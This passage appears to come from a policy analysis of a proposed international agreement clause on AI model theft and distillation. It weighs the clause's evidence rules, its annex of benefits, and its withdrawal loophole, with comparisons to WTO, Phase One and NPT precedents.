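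Evidence is still the clause's weakest part. The experts could look at account records, payment details and training records that neither company would publish, and they could draw conclusions from a refusal to provide them, as the WTO panel did in the dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia. That should be enough for many distillation cases. But if an intelligence agency carried out the theft, the victim's government is unlikely to show its best proof to an expert chosen by its rival. The third expert might also be hard to find, because few people understand frontier models well and most of them work for companies with an interest in the result.

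The response to a violation depends on the benefits listed in the annex. Under the Phase One trade agreement, the complaining government decides for itself whether a violation occurred, while here it must first persuade two of the three experts. The accused government knows in advance which benefits it could lose and that it can keep them by stopping. But the annex has to contain something valuable, such as chip licences or access to models for defending software, and American politicians are currently unwilling to offer China much of either. If the annex were empty, the clause would be better drafted than the 2015 pledge but otherwise similar.

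Withdrawal is a problem for any agreement about knowledge. North Korea built up a nuclear programme during its years in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then announced its withdrawal in January 2003. A government could similarly steal a model, give notice and wait for its withdrawal to take effect. The agreement's last paragraph keeps the stolen weights off limits after that, but the experts' reports and the annex would no longer apply. A model stolen on the day of the notice might be worth little by then, but a stolen training method could still be useful.
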